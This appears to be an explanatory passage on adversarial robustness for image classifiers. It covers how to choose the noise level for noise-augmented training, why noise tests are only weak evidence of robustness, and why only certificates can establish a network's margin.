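For noise training, the standard deviation per pixel (σ) is a better guide than the total length of the noise vector. Noisy copies push the decision boundary outwards only if some of them reach it. In any dimension, noise with σ about 0.4 times the desired margin crosses a flat boundary at that distance 1% of the time. For a margin of 0.5 on images with values between 0 and 1, this suggests starting near σ = 0.2. Experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest that accuracy may already suffer at 0.3, so σ is best chosen by comparing several values on validation images, including attacked ones.

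Adding fresh noise in every pass takes no more computation than reusing fixed noisy copies, and it avoids dependence on a single random set. Reaching 3,073 copies per CIFAR-10 image would not produce a sudden improvement, because training does not select the worst classifier that fits the data. The experiments support using spare computing time for adversarial steps and additional realistic images.

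Testing with random noise is a quick way to reveal a failed defence. Ford and colleagues found that several published defences that stronger attacks had broken also did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise. Passing this check is only weak evidence of robustness, as the panda photograph illustrates. A serious test needs strong iterative attacks on images outside the training set, run until more steps stop lowering the accuracy. It should also cover more than one norm, since protection against small changes to every pixel may not extend to rotations or to larger changes in a few pixels.

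The counting theorems cannot replace such a test, because the number of added training points does not by itself determine a network's margin. Even after training on a million noisy copies of every image, a network could still have an error right beside one of them, since real networks often violate the assumption that they give one label to the whole convex hull of nearby same-label points. A network trained without any copies could also have a large margin. A failed attack can make that plausible, but only a certificate for that particular network can establish it.
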